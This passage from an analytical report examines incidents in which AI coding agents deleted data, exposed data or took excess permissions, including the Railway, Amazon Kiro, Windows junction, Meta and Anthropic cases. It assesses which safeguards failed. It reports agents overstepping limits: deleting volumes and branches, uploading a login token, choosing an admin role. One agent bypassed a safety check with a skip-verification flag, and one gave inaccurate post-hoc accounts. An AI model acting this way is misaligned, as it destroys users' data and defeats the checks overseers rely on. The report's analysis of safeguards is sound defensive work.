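A check in the harness could easily have detected this request, because the command contained the word `volumeDelete`. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so the harness couldn't have told from it whether the volume belonged to staging or to the live system. Railway was in a better position to know. It now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and explains in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that an overeager agent should not be able to wipe out data with one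 request. Because Railway itself delays the deletion, the protection applies whichever tool or script the agent uses.

Crane's account was written about 30 hours after the deletion, when three months of reservations seemed to be gone and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

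### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, who summarised the newspaper's report for Reuters, wrote that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

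Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent may choose a destructive step that a badly configured role permits. Amazon didn't say in its statement who or what issued the deletion. The accounts also leave out whether the engineer approved it, in which case a human check failed, or had set Kiro not to ask, in which case there was no check at that point. A narrower role would have stopped the deletion either way.

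Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that nobody else had to review the earlier change. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

### Faulty scripts and bad advice

Some agents do damage through a bug in a program they wrote. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* describes a developer's report from September 2026 that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files of a Windows project in under two minutes. The agent had written a clean-up script that failed to recognise certain links between folders. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies these links as junctions, which make a folder stored in one place appear in another. A script that mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder can delete everything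 in the folder it links to.

A judge that compares actions with the user's request would have had difficulty catching this fault, because it apparently lay in the script's code and not in its purpose. A limit on deletions, enforced by the operating system, could have stopped the script after the first hundred files. Staging the changes would also have worked, as long as the user noticed the missing files before committing. Git alone couldn't undo the damage because the script had also damaged the project's Git data. Another developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory to a similar fault, a collision between variables, while Claude was testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

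ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta in March 2026 in which a person carried out the harmful step. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an agent analyse it. The agent answered without permission. An employee followed its advice, which exposed large amounts of data for more than two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and gave it the second-highest severity rating.

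The agent's harness could presumably have held the answer until its user approved it, but a reviewer would still have had to notice that the advice was wrong. A check on the agent's own actions would have missed the change that exposed the data. Only a control on the data's permissions, applied to both people and agents, could have caught that change.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" deleted shared branches. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness but doesn't say which checks were in place.

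The branch deletion and the migrations needed credentials that reached shared systems, so a narrower credential or a rule on the server could have stopped them. The transfer of the token would have been harder to stop because it went to a machine inside the company, which a list of approved addresses might well have included. A check would have had to recognise the token in the outgoing data or stop the agent from reading it.

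In another case in the log, a deployment command failed a preliminary safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. An agent running commands for a person can skip any check that the person can skip, unless something else blocks the option.

Anthropic says that auto mode would block the branch deletion and the skipped verification. The judge is designed to do this, but it often failed to in the independent tests with similarly vague requests.

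Anthropic also reports three actions that the judge did stop inside the company:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The judge refused, and the harness asked the user what to do next.
- In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
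- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account.

The judge received all three actions as tool calls and blocked them before they ran. Each was clearly at odds with the request or destructive. A fixed rule might have allowed the administrator role, because creating such a role is sometimes legitimate. Anthropic doesn't say whether another safeguard would have stopped the actions if the judge had missed them. The agent's credentials may have allowed it to grant the role and delete the jobs. If so, the judge was compensating for excessive permissions.

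### Excess authority, open routes and wrong verdicts

The damage could have come from authority the agent shouldn't have had, a route without a check, or a check that gave the wrong answer. The accounts support these explanations to different degrees:

| Case | Excess authority | Route without a check | Check that erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, a development session could change live data | Yes, the freeze was only an instruction | None reported |
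| PocketOS | Yes, a token for domains could delete volumes | Yes, one route had no delay | Unknown for Cursor's guardrails |
| Amazon | Yes, by Amazon's account | Unknown | Unknown, depends on whether the engineer approved |
| Windows project | Unclear, since clean-up requires deleting files | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Perhaps, if the agent didn't need to post | Yes, the agent answered without permission | A person trusted bad advice |
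| Anthropic's branches | Probably, if the task was local | Unknown | Unknown |

Excess authority is the explanation with the most support. It appears in accounts of the SaaStr, Railway and Amazon incidents, and the three companies that ran the systems involved all tightened access or delayed deletion afterwards. A Swedish reality show may be another example. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the final cut of the coming season, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. However, a company whose product did the damage has reason to prefer this explanation because it shifts the blame to whoever granted the permissions.

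The explanations also overlap. PocketOS lost its database only because an agent used a token it had found, the token could delete volumes, and at least one route to deletion had no delay. Fixing either of the last two would have prevented the immediate loss.

None of the damage cases clearly documents a technical check that examined the action and wrongly approved it. Crane describes the closest case, an earlier failure in which an agent deleted files although Cursor's planning mode should have restricted it to reading. Cursor acknowledged a bug in how it enforced that mode. Wrong approvals are probably more common than these cases suggest, because reports seldom record what a permission prompt showed or whether anyone saw one. Zhong and colleagues also found that weak user review was a common factor in the reports of damaged files they examined.

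### Why the cases give no rates

Incidents become public when the damage is large, the victim is angry or the story is strange. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. We also can't tell from these cases how often agents cause harm without knowing how many tasks they completed safely. Claude appears often in these reports, but that doesn't show it is more dangerous than other models, since it may have more users.

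The number of cases is uncertain. Several outlets reported the deletion of 48,000 files (e.g. Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*), but the coverage seems to come from one developer's report. People also count some events as agent failures although no agent acted. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, traces some recent outages to faulty patches that IT teams had installed to fix security flaws found by AI.

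The agents' explanations are weak evidence too. The Replit agent said that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it may not match what caused the action. The Replit agent was also wrong about the rollback, which could be checked. Server logs of the requests are better evidence, though they don't show why the agent made them.

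Prevented incidents are reported even more selectively. If a database refuses a deletion because the agent's login is read-only, it returns an error message and nobody writes about it. Most of the successes that become public are reported by companies that sell the check involved. Anthropic chose its three examples and didn't publish a matching list of actions inside the company that the judge wrongly allowed.

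Anthropic also cites Gusto, a customer, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", because about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a refusal by the judge. False positives alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, if the errors are independent. Someone would have to examine the refused actions to know whether the judge prevented any harm at Gusto.
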